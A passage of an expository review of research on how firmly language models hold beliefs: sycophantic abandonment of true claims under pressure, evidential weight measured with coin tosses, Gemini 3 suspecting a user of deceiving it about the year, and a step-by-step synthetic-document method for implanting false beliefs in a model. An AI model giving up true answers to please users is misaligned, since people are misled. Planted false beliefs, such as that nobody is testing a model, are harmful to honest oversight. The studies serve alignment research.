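All eight of the October models abandoned the claim under social pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted the same appeals. They pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create, rejected the premise behind it, and held to the claim even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They were more vulnerable to the argument about knowledge. Typically a model conceded a general point about its training, applied that concession to the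 claim, and then withdrew the claim. The most resistant models withdrew it only after the user began describing their argumentative habits to them.

Developers have trained recent models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users regardless of the truth. Sokol and colleagues can't tell whether this training explains the change. They suggest checking whether the resistance extends to kinds of pressure and claims that the training didn't cover.

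The results depend on what the researchers call an any-run criterion. Their chart marks a turn if the model gave way at that turn in at least one of the five conversations. If a model gives way in one conversation in ten, the chance of seeing this at least once in five independent conversations is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Over 25 conversations covering all five claims, the chance is 93%. The real conversations were probably more alike than this assumes, because the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The criterion can show that a model can give way, but not that it usually does.

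The paper doesn't report how often models gave way, or how often they suspended judgement rather than endorsing the falsehood. Declining to say whether the Earth is flat may be a philosophical mistake, but saying that it is flat tells the user something false. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way or ran for all twenty turns. Only conversations that ran to the end could show whether models later returned to the truth.

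The larger gap is that the experiment had no matched peripheral claims. The researchers consider Madrid's status as capital the most peripheral of the five claims, but they selected it as a well-integrated fact, and one claim can't represent a whole class. A model might take fifteen turns to give up a claim about arithmetic and only two to give up an obscure date, in which case it would still be protecting the more central belief more strongly. Sokol and colleagues accept this limitation. They conclude that the five claims were not protected under all the tested conditions, which counts against treating them as hinges but is little evidence of whether they are better protected than other claims.

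The study had no human participants, but Sokol and colleagues predict that people given the same script would more often concede that they couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway. A model that did this would not have counted as giving way, so their observation that no model did it at the point where it gave way adds little.

The sceptical challenges also complicate the idea that a model should give up its other beliefs before a central one. For a language model, the assumption that its training data are broadly reliable is more central than any of the five claims, since all five depend on it. A model that abandoned that assumption would be right to lose confidence in the shape of the Earth, but it should also lose confidence in nearly everything else. A researcher could test for this by asking the model about unrelated facts immediately after it gives up a claim. If it is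 still sure that water contains hydrogen, it has not applied the sceptical argument consistently.

### Facts with well-known neighbours

Xu and colleagues studied why some much less central facts resist revision more than others. In a pilot experiment, they collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they placed each question after a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents gave that answer.

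Their explanation is that a model can memorise an answer without knowing much about its subject. To measure this, they wrote neighbouring questions for each fact, about eight on average, that someone who understood the fact should be able to answer. The neighbour-consistency score is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the proportion of attempts in which the model gets the original fact right, and p₁ to pₘ are the same proportions for the m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always gets the fact right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product for the neighbours is 0.36, its fourth root is 0.77, and so the score is 0.77. Because the proportions are multiplied, a single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score down to zero.

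In one example of a low score, a model consistently answered Belfast when asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began. But it answered no when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County. When given a misleading passage that put Burnham Junction, rather than Belfast, in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction. The change makes some sense because the new answer fits the model's mistaken belief that Belfast is outside the county.

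For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues built 2,000 questions and kept those that each model answered with perfect consistency. They compared the 35% with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest, adding one piece of misleading context, either from a peer or from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. Some of the context contradicted the right answer, and some contained true but distracting statements about a wrong one. Without the misleading context, accuracy was at least 99% in every group.

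| Model | Misleading peer: low score | Misleading peer: high score | Misleading source: low score | Misleading source: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

High-score facts did better by about 8 to 12 percentage points in every comparison. The gap did not clearly grow or shrink across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also remained when the researchers calculated the score from only a fifth of the neighbours.

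These facts are less fragile than the 33.8% figure suggests. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B still got 62% of the low-score facts and 81% of the high-score facts right when every peer gave the wrong answer. The result may have been so much lower in the pilot because the pilot used different questions and prompts. The model also did considerably better when a single peer gave the correct answer, just as a single dissenter helped people resist the majority in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments.

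Familiarity could explain the link between the score and resistance. Xu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate each fact from 1 to 10 for how well known and how difficult it was. The high-score facts had a median popularity of about 7, compared with about 4 for the low-score facts, and were also rated easier. A model's training data will contain more about a famous person than an obscure one. This would help the model answer neighbouring questions and make its original answer harder to change, even if the neighbouring facts didn't make that answer more stable. Xu and colleagues don't compare high-score and low-score facts of equal familiarity, which would separate the two explanations.

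Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee equal confidence across facts either. A model that gives the right answer 95% of the time still has a 21% chance of getting 30 out of 30. The low-score group may therefore contain more facts for which the model's initial confidence was slightly lower.

Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it hadn't known, training it to give the same answer whatever passage came before the question. Its accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The passages included general web text as well as text about neighbouring facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neighbouring facts mattered. The model may have learned to disregard whatever precedes a question, which would also make it harder to correct.

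Even if the neighbours do matter, the score measures how much a model knows around a fact, not how much depends on it. A model could know everything about Marcelo Viana's career and still have to change almost none of its other beliefs on learning that someone else was vice-president in 2012. Familiarity seems closer to evidential weight than to centrality. A fact that appeared in thousands of training documents is like the coin that has been tossed a thousand times, so a few contrary reports should change the model's belief in it less.

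### Changed belief or accommodation

Many tests don't distinguish a changed belief from accommodation, in which a model goes along with the user but still represents the claim as false. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes an evaluation that treats a model's first answer as its real assessment and counts any later change as sycophancy, so by definition no later answer can count as a change of mind.

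One way to test whether a model changes its answer to please the user is to tell it that the user won't see the answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong suggestion. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that only factual accuracy counted. The wrong suggestion shifted the models' answers about as much when only the grader would see them as when the user would. In a separate task where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply, the models used that information correctly, which shows that they could distinguish the two conditions.

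This is good evidence against the idea that models know the right answer and only pretend to agree with the user. It is weaker evidence that their beliefs have changed in any deeper sense. A person trained for years to defer to customers might do so even on a form that no customer will read. Training could give a model the same habit, which would persist without an audience.

Shapira and colleagues found further evidence that deference to users is part of a general readiness to accept information from the prompt. The models followed the same wrong claim more often when it came from a source described as reliable than from the user. Models that resisted users also resisted these sources. When half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

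They also found that deferring to users and following reliable sources share a mechanism in two smaller open-weight models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with users, and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less, but also responded less to reliable sources, including when the source was right. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

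These results concern plain statements about exam questions and may not carry over to appeals to friendship or the long sceptical arguments that Sokol and colleagues used. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the internal mechanisms can differ depending on how the user influences the model. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual deference shares a mechanism with flattery or excessive validation of users' feelings and moral views.

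Another approach is to have models reconsider answers they gave under misleading context. When Xu and colleagues did this, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on low-score facts rose from 70.8% to 83.5%. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that such gains occur just because models tend to switch answers when questioned. Tran took 81 questions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected two of them and starting a fresh conversation corrected none, whereas supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. If re-asking doesn't produce knowledge that a model lacks, the models in Xu's experiment probably still had the right answer available when they gave the wrong one.

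Tran also compared four measures of confidence across the same conversations. One was the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. On Qwen2.5-7B, this probability changed little in most conversations, but it fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a user got the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model appears to have been giving answers to which it assigned a low probability of being true, which looks like accommodation. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability of the answer's wording often rose. Tran concludes that the four measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Whether a researcher finds that a belief has changed could therefore depend on which measure they use.

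Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a probe of the model's internal activity can't settle the matter alone. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, to distinguish true from false answers to general questions. They then had the model process conversations in which an AI makes strange claims, for example about its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probe classified false answers on the topic of the conversation as true and true ones as false.

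When a script had two AIs argue over whether they were conscious, the model's internal representation flipped back and forth as it took each side in turn. The representation moved far less after a science-fiction story on a similar theme, which the model could recognise as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play rather than changes in belief, though they tested few conversations and did not establish the mechanism.

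The change was also mostly limited to the topic discussed. After the conversation about chakras, the model's accuracy on questions about them fell from 77.8% to zero, but its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. If the models that gave way to Sokol and colleagues' sceptical arguments behaved similarly, they withdrew one claim and kept their other beliefs, which people who had truly stopped trusting everything they had ever read could not do.

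## How much contrary evidence a model's belief is worth

Whether a model gives up a claim in an experiment depends partly on how much evidence the experimenter supplied, so a more informative measure is the belief's evidential weight, the number of new observations it is worth. Coin tosses can be used to measure this weight because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to compare with the model's.

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another 20 times in 40. Someone who started out knowing nothing about either coin should have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. If each then lands heads, the credence rises to 0.6 for the first coin but only to 0.512 for the second.

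These figures come from a simple rule. After k heads in n tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

To derive the rule, let θ be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads, and suppose that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. A particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which averages k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)! over all values of θ. The same sequence followed by another head has an average probability of (k + 1)!(n − k)! / (n + 2)!. Dividing the second average by the first gives the rule. This is the earlier updating formula for coins, with a starting average of 0.5 and a starting weight of two observations.

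### Separating the answer from its weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this idea to measure evidential weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model a belief about a coin, added new tosses and recorded how far its prediction moved.

Let the old evidence be n tosses, of which a proportion π landed heads, and the new evidence m tosses, of which a proportion κ did. The Bayesian prediction is then

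p = (1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2).

The researchers varied π and κ and fitted a straight line to the model's predictions:

p = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here a is how much of the old belief remains, and S is how much the new observations contribute. The weight of the old belief, measured in new observations, is

w = m × a / S.

For a Bayesian, a is n / (n + m + 2) and S is m / (n + m + 2), so a / S is n / m and w is n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.20 and w is 64. If a model's slopes were both 0.4, w would be 16, so the model would be giving the 64 old tosses the weight of only 16. Because w depends on the ratio of the slopes, it doesn't change if a model squeezes all its probabilities towards the middle, which shrinks both slopes by the same factor.

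There were six ways of giving a model its belief.

| Method | What the researchers did | What the belief should be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Listed the outcomes of n tosses in order | n |
| Summary | Stated the numbers of heads and tails | n |
| Told rate | Quoted a source's estimate and the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | Told the model to assume a certain probability | No evidence should change it |
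| Steering | Added a pattern to the model's internal activations that imitates a different record | The same as the record |
| Transplant | Copied activations from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss one | 64 |

The last two methods require access to a model's activations, and the researchers could interpret the results in only three of the models.

They also asked how many heads to expect in the coin's next 100 tosses and how likely the next toss was to land heads. A Bayesian would answer both questions with the same number, giving the second as a percentage.

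### What 64 tosses were worth

The table shows the weights for the question about the next toss. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the correct weight is always 64.

| Model | Record of 64 tosses | Summary of 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
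| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Across both questions, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary was worth 9 to 151. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models and 2.1 in the six smaller ones.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-32B gave the summary about five times the weight of the record (128 observations against 24), while Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary less than half the weight of the record (9 against 20). Some of these figures are averages of very different answers. Qwen3-235B gave the summary an average weight of 100 observations, but 74% of its answers ignored the new tosses and repeated the original proportion of heads.

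Even the layout of the text affected how much Llama-3.1-8B revised its prediction. When 16 new outcomes followed a record of 64 on a separate line, the model's probability of heads on the next outcome rose with the share of heads among the new outcomes at a slope of 0.36, well above the Bayesian value of 0.20. When the new outcomes were on the same line as the record, the slope was zero.

Li and colleagues also compared records and summaries that had led a model to the same estimate, to within two percentage points. After 16 more tosses, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record in four of the six smaller models, and less than half as far in a fifth model. The "different future" in the paper's title refers to this gap, which doesn't always come from a difference in weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate from the summary moved further even though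 the two weights were almost equal. That model's estimates followed summaries closely but records only loosely, so its estimates from records probably moved less because the model was compressing them into a narrower range.

When given no earlier tosses, Llama-3.1-8B behaved as if it had seen 887 tosses, and Qwen3-8B as if it had seen about 20. This could reflect a background assumption that coins are usually fair. However, the researchers had to calculate these figures from S alone, so compression doesn't cancel out and may have inflated them.

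A rate that the model has been told is harder to evaluate, because a Bayesian would not give it a fixed weight. For example, a source that is right 95% of the time might report that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, with every rate equally likely if the source is wrong. If 12 of the next 16 tosses land heads, the probability that the source is right rises to 0.99. If only 4 do, it falls to 0.01, and predictions should then depend almost entirely on the tosses. When asked about the next 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B both discounted unreliable sources from the start and dropped their claims when the evidence contradicted them. Llama-3.1-8B kept the rate it was told whatever the observed tosses showed, but when asked about only the next toss, it gave that rate the weight of 54 observations.

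### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate a belief's probability again from the input text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it. The evidence would then carry only as much weight as the model recovers from that text, which would explain why layout and wording matter so much.

Steering experiments in two models fit this account. The researchers altered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B so that each predicted the next toss as if it had read a different record of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the altered belief remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for beliefs from real records. A passage of the same length about a town library didn't weaken the altered belief, so the new tosses must have caused the loss. The researchers think the belief faded because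 the models had no matching record to re-read.

Another experiment kept the record but blocked Llama-3.1-8B from attending back to the first 48 of the record's 64 outcomes. The model had already processed the other 16 with those 48 in view, so its activations at those 16 could still have held a running tally. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its earlier level, and its weight to 29%. Li and colleagues note that this result does not rule out a separate store of weight.

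Qwen3.8-27B is an exception. It kept 40% of an altered belief after 16 tosses, more than the 29% it kept of a belief based on a real record. Most of its layers pass forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier word directly. This might explain the result, but the researchers had no similar model without this feature for comparison.

Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering the next-toss question, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 observations, whether presented as a record or a summary. Without reasoning, they had been worth 17 to 30 as a record and 16 to 107 as a summary. In their reasoning, the models usually counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They relied on these written counts even when the counts were wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B's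 miscount affected the result, its answer matched the miscount.

Not all language models make these errors either. The researchers asked the questions of three proprietary models, which they could study only through their replies. Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning switched off, gave both records and summaries of 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol, with its reasoning off, gave records about the right weight but gave summaries a weight of only 39 to 49.

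### Strength and weight in human judgement

People also have trouble taking the amount of evidence into account. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight, and Tversky summarised this work in a report to its funder, *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible the writer is. In a series of coin tosses, strength is the proportion of heads and weight is the number of tosses. People tend to respond too much to strength and too little to weight.

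Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After five heads in five tosses, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.88. It is also 0.88 after 19 heads in 33 tosses, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and that surplus is five in both cases. On Tversky's account, people will be too confident after the first result and not confident enough after the second.

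The same bias can explain two findings that seem to conflict. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards found that people changed their minds too little when they saw large samples of moderately strong evidence. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that researchers were too confident that results from small samples would hold up. In another study, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would act in a series of games. They were overconfident in their predictions about the stranger and slightly underconfident in their predictions about themselves.

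The smaller models in the coin experiment made a similar mistake with summaries. When the stated number of tosses rose from 8 to 64, the weight of the summary should have grown eightfold. It grew at most 3.5-fold in the three smallest models, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell under both questions. But the weight grew 15-fold in Qwen3.8-27B when the question was about the next 100 tosses, so not all models share the human bias. The human studies also used a different measure. They recorded how confident people were after seeing evidence, not how far further evidence would move them.

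Tversky's report describes a closer parallel to the effect of wording. People predicted companies' 1987 market value from their profit rank and their 1986 market value in dollars. Those who predicted in dollars gave the 1986 value twice as much relative weight as those who predicted a rank. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to information in the same form as the answer. Likewise, the smallest models' estimates followed a stated rate or count more closely than a list of outcomes, which the models would have had to convert into a number.

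### How firmly models hold what they learned in training

The coin in these experiments existed only in the prompt. The weight of a belief learned in training is harder to measure, because nobody can say how many observations the training text was worth. Researchers have instead measured how much a passage shifts the model's answers.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two scores for this. Let q be a question about some person, place or thing, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and let c be a passage placed before it. The persuasion score of the passage is

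ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where the sum is over all possible answers a. The probability p(a | c, q) is the one the model gives to an answer after reading the passage, and p(a | q) is the average of that probability over all the passages. The score is zero if the passage leaves the answers at this average, and it increases as they move away from it.

The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score across passages, weighted by how likely each passage is:

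χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q).

A model's susceptibility is the mutual information between the passage and the answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. Suppose two passages are equally likely, and one names Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia while the other names Oz. A model that always answers Ljubljana has a susceptibility of zero. A model that always repeats the passage gives each answer half the time, so its susceptibility is log 2, or about 0.69.

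The persuasion score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer a passage brings the model's answers to a chosen target. In the simplest version, the score is the increase in the target's probability. If a passage claiming that Brazilians speak French raises the probability of "French" from 0.02 to 0.72, the score is 0.70. Another version gives partial credit for answers that move closer to the target without reaching it. When the target is a film rating of 9 out of 9, moving from a 3 to a 7 covers four of the nine points on the scale and scores 0.44.

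Their film experiment gave Qwen-2.5-7B up to ten negative reviews of a film it had rated highly. Ten reviews changed its score about as much as one did. For films it had rated poorly, adding positive reviews had only a weak effect. When the reviews all agreed, the score they produced together was close to the average of the scores they produced separately. A reader who treated each review as independent evidence would usually change their rating more after ten reviews than after one. But ChatGPT had written all the reviews, and a reader who recognised this might reasonably have given the later ones little weight.

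### Whether familiarity makes a fact harder to dislodge

If training works like accumulating observations, models should hold more firmly to facts about things they have read about often. Du and colleagues tested this with 122 types of question, each asked about 50 real people, places or things and 50 invented ones. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 types for open questions and 61 for yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed none.

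Susceptibility had a modest negative correlation (−0.23) with how often a name and its answer appeared near each other in the training text. The decline was clearest at the upper limit of susceptibility. Rare pairs ranged from very resistant to very susceptible, whereas common pairs were seldom very susceptible.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that how often a fact changes can affect a model's response to contrary evidence more than how well known the fact is. Three models with about 7 billion parameters read passages that either stated a fact correctly or replaced the answer with a wrong one. The models switched to the passage's answer in 61 to 78% of cases, depending on the model, when Wikidata's editors had never changed the fact, but in only 45 to 61% when editors had changed it more than once. For the changeable facts in Llama-2, the number of edits correlated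 at −0.27 with how far passages shifted the answers, compared with 0.10 for the popularity of the subject.

This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a reasoner should readily accept news about facts that often change. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training leaves the model with several competing answers to questions about these facts, which make it harder for the model to adopt a new one. The models may have revised their answers about unchanging facts more readily simply because they often had no correct belief to begin with. Without a passage, they answered at most 13% of those questions correctly.

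None of these studies measures resistance as a number of observations. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and one directly on the target probability, and then comparing how quickly each revises it. That would show whether training on more evidence makes a belief harder to revise.

### Changing a prior in the prompt

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured resistance by counting how many peers had to endorse a claim before a model accepted it. The model was given a claim, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and the number of peers out of ten who had accepted it, and had to adopt or decline the claim. The threshold was the number of endorsements at which the model became more likely to adopt the claim than to decline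 it. The two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, are small by current standards.

The prompt could also install one of three kinds of prior belief, and each moved the threshold:

- A prior about the claim. Telling Qwen that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap substantially raised the number of endorsements it needed to accept 22°C.
- A prior about the source. Telling Mistral that its sources were nearly always right, instead of unreliable, lowered the threshold by up to 8.9 peers.
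- A prior about the model's own disposition. Depending on how much it told Qwen to trust its own judgement over its peers, the prompt could move the threshold across the whole range.

The weather prior is the best example of a background assumption. The claim and the endorsements stayed the same, but the model needed more endorsements to accept the claim once it believed something else about the weather. The disposition prior's prompt told the model that "peers barely move you", so the result may show only that the model follows instructions. Even the default prompt said that the model tended to accept what enough trusted peers accepted.

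In Bayes' rule, a prior about the claim sets the starting odds, and a prior about the source determines how much each endorsement changes them. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 27, and each independent endorsement from an expert triples them. Three endorsements bring the odds to even. If the sources are less reliable and each endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.44, it takes nine. A claim that starts at 1 to 9 needs two expert endorsements or six from the less reliable sources, so the source's reliability makes less difference when the claim is more plausible. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that adding up separate effects for claim, source and disposition explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. The remaining variation could include the interaction that Bayes' rule predicts, but they didn't test for it.

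The researchers also simulated groups of 30 agents, a few of which always believed the claim. Once the whole group had accepted it, the others kept believing it even after the researchers removed these permanent believers. Each remaining agent still saw that all its peers accepted the claim, so this result isn't evidence that individual agents' beliefs had become entrenched.

### When a model disputes the date

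Outside experiments, models also rely on a background assumption about the current year. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3, which would not accept that it was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it rejected Karpathy's repeated attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

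Another user, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw the same assumption affect an ordinary task. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a request for the model to edit nonfiction about recent events. According to the summary of the model's reasoning, it had to treat the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. These anecdotes about one model don't show how often this happened.

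More proof from the same person might not help change a model's belief. Suppose a model has a credence of only 0.01 that the year is 2025, and assigns a 10% chance to a user faking articles from 2025 if it were still 2024. Seeing such an article raises its credence to 0.09. A second article adds almost nothing, because someone who would fake one would presumably fake another. A web search is different because the user doesn't control the results. If a search in 2024 had only a one in a thousand chance of returning news from 2025, finding such news would raise the credence from 0.09 to 0.99.

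With these invented figures, the model's suspicion of the user follows from Bayes' rule, and the mistake is the initial credence of 0.01. Developers release a model after its training data end, and people then use it for months or years. A model should therefore expect the date to be later than anything in its training data before a user says so.

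## Overwriting what a model learned in training

When Gemini 3 accepted that the year was 2025, its belief changed only for that conversation. A lasting change requires altering the model's weights. Developers may want to do this to update outdated facts or remove dangerous knowledge, and safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. Altering beliefs this way also helps researchers study entrenchment, because they choose the new belief and know which old one it must replace.

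### Three ways to implant a claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of making a model hold a false claim. Work on each claim started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. This description covers questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

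The simplest method is a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

A direct edit changes the weights at one chosen place. The editing algorithm, AlphaEdit, treats part of a layer of the model as a lookup table that links a subject to what the model knows about it. To change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, it goes through three steps:

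1. It searches for the layer that holds the existing fact.
2. It records the internal activations that stand for the subject and for the new answer.
3. It calculates a small change to that layer's weights that makes the subject lead to the new answer, while disturbing the layer's response to 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text as little as possible.

Each edit handles one short statement, so the researchers had to break every description into separate sentences.

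Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on invented documents that all presuppose the claim:

1. A language model lists kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind.
2. It writes the documents, each about 500 tokens long, and revises them so that they support the claim clearly and consistently.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
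4. They train the target model to predict this text, much as in pretraining, but don't train it to predict the marker.

The marker and the web pages are there to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility. The last column refers to a strict test of the model's internal activations, which is discussed later.

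| Grade | Claims | Example | Document-trained claims that the strict probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | None |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Event before the model's training data end | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | All |

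Belief depth measures how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It covers whether the model uses the claim in tasks only distantly related to it, maintains the claim when challenged, and represents the claim internally as it represents genuine knowledge.

For the claim about cakes, the distant tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The challenges included telling the model that it had been finetuned on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

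| Method | Use in distant tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Frequent, but much less so for egregious claims | Belief often collapsed |
| Direct edit | Rare | Little belief to begin with |
| Synthetic documents | Frequent, but less so for egregious claims | Belief mostly held, except for egregious claims |

One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had actually rejected it. When told that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model gave the true result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one and invented a margin of 52% to 48%.

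Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It reversed its conclusion partway through in at most 10% of cases. With the more plausible claims, the reversals usually went from the truth to the implanted falsehood.

The researchers also trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones using the models' internal activations, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified most of the false claims as true and the original beliefs as false. The most egregious claims were again the exception. But the probe is too lenient a test, because its results were similar for prompted and document-trained claims, even though the prompted models abandoned theirs when questioned.

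In the strict version, Slocum and colleagues searched for any single direction in the activations that separates truth from implanted falsehood. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could succeed just by recognising recent synthetic training.

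The model may still believe a claim that the probe flags. The researchers analysed one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, which does suggest doubt, and partly on features for what is normal or expected. The synthetic documents described things as surprising far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

The central result is that implanted claims contradicting basic world knowledge stayed brittle and distinguishable from genuine knowledge. This result is partly built into the design, because the researchers graded claims using rules of thumb for how hard they would be to implant. But a separate measurement also supports it. Before training, the researchers had the model choose between the true and false versions of each claim. On most tests, the probability it assigned to the false version accounted for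 roughly 60% of the variation in how well implantation worked.

That finding is about prior credence, not centrality. The egregious grade includes both the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which would force a model to revise almost everything else it believes, and the claim about cakes, which affects few beliefs outside cooking.

Success with the most recent events is also less impressive, because the documents about them had hardly anything to overwrite. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the model often already gave a higher probability to the false versions, in which those events did not happen.

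### Using a law and calling it false

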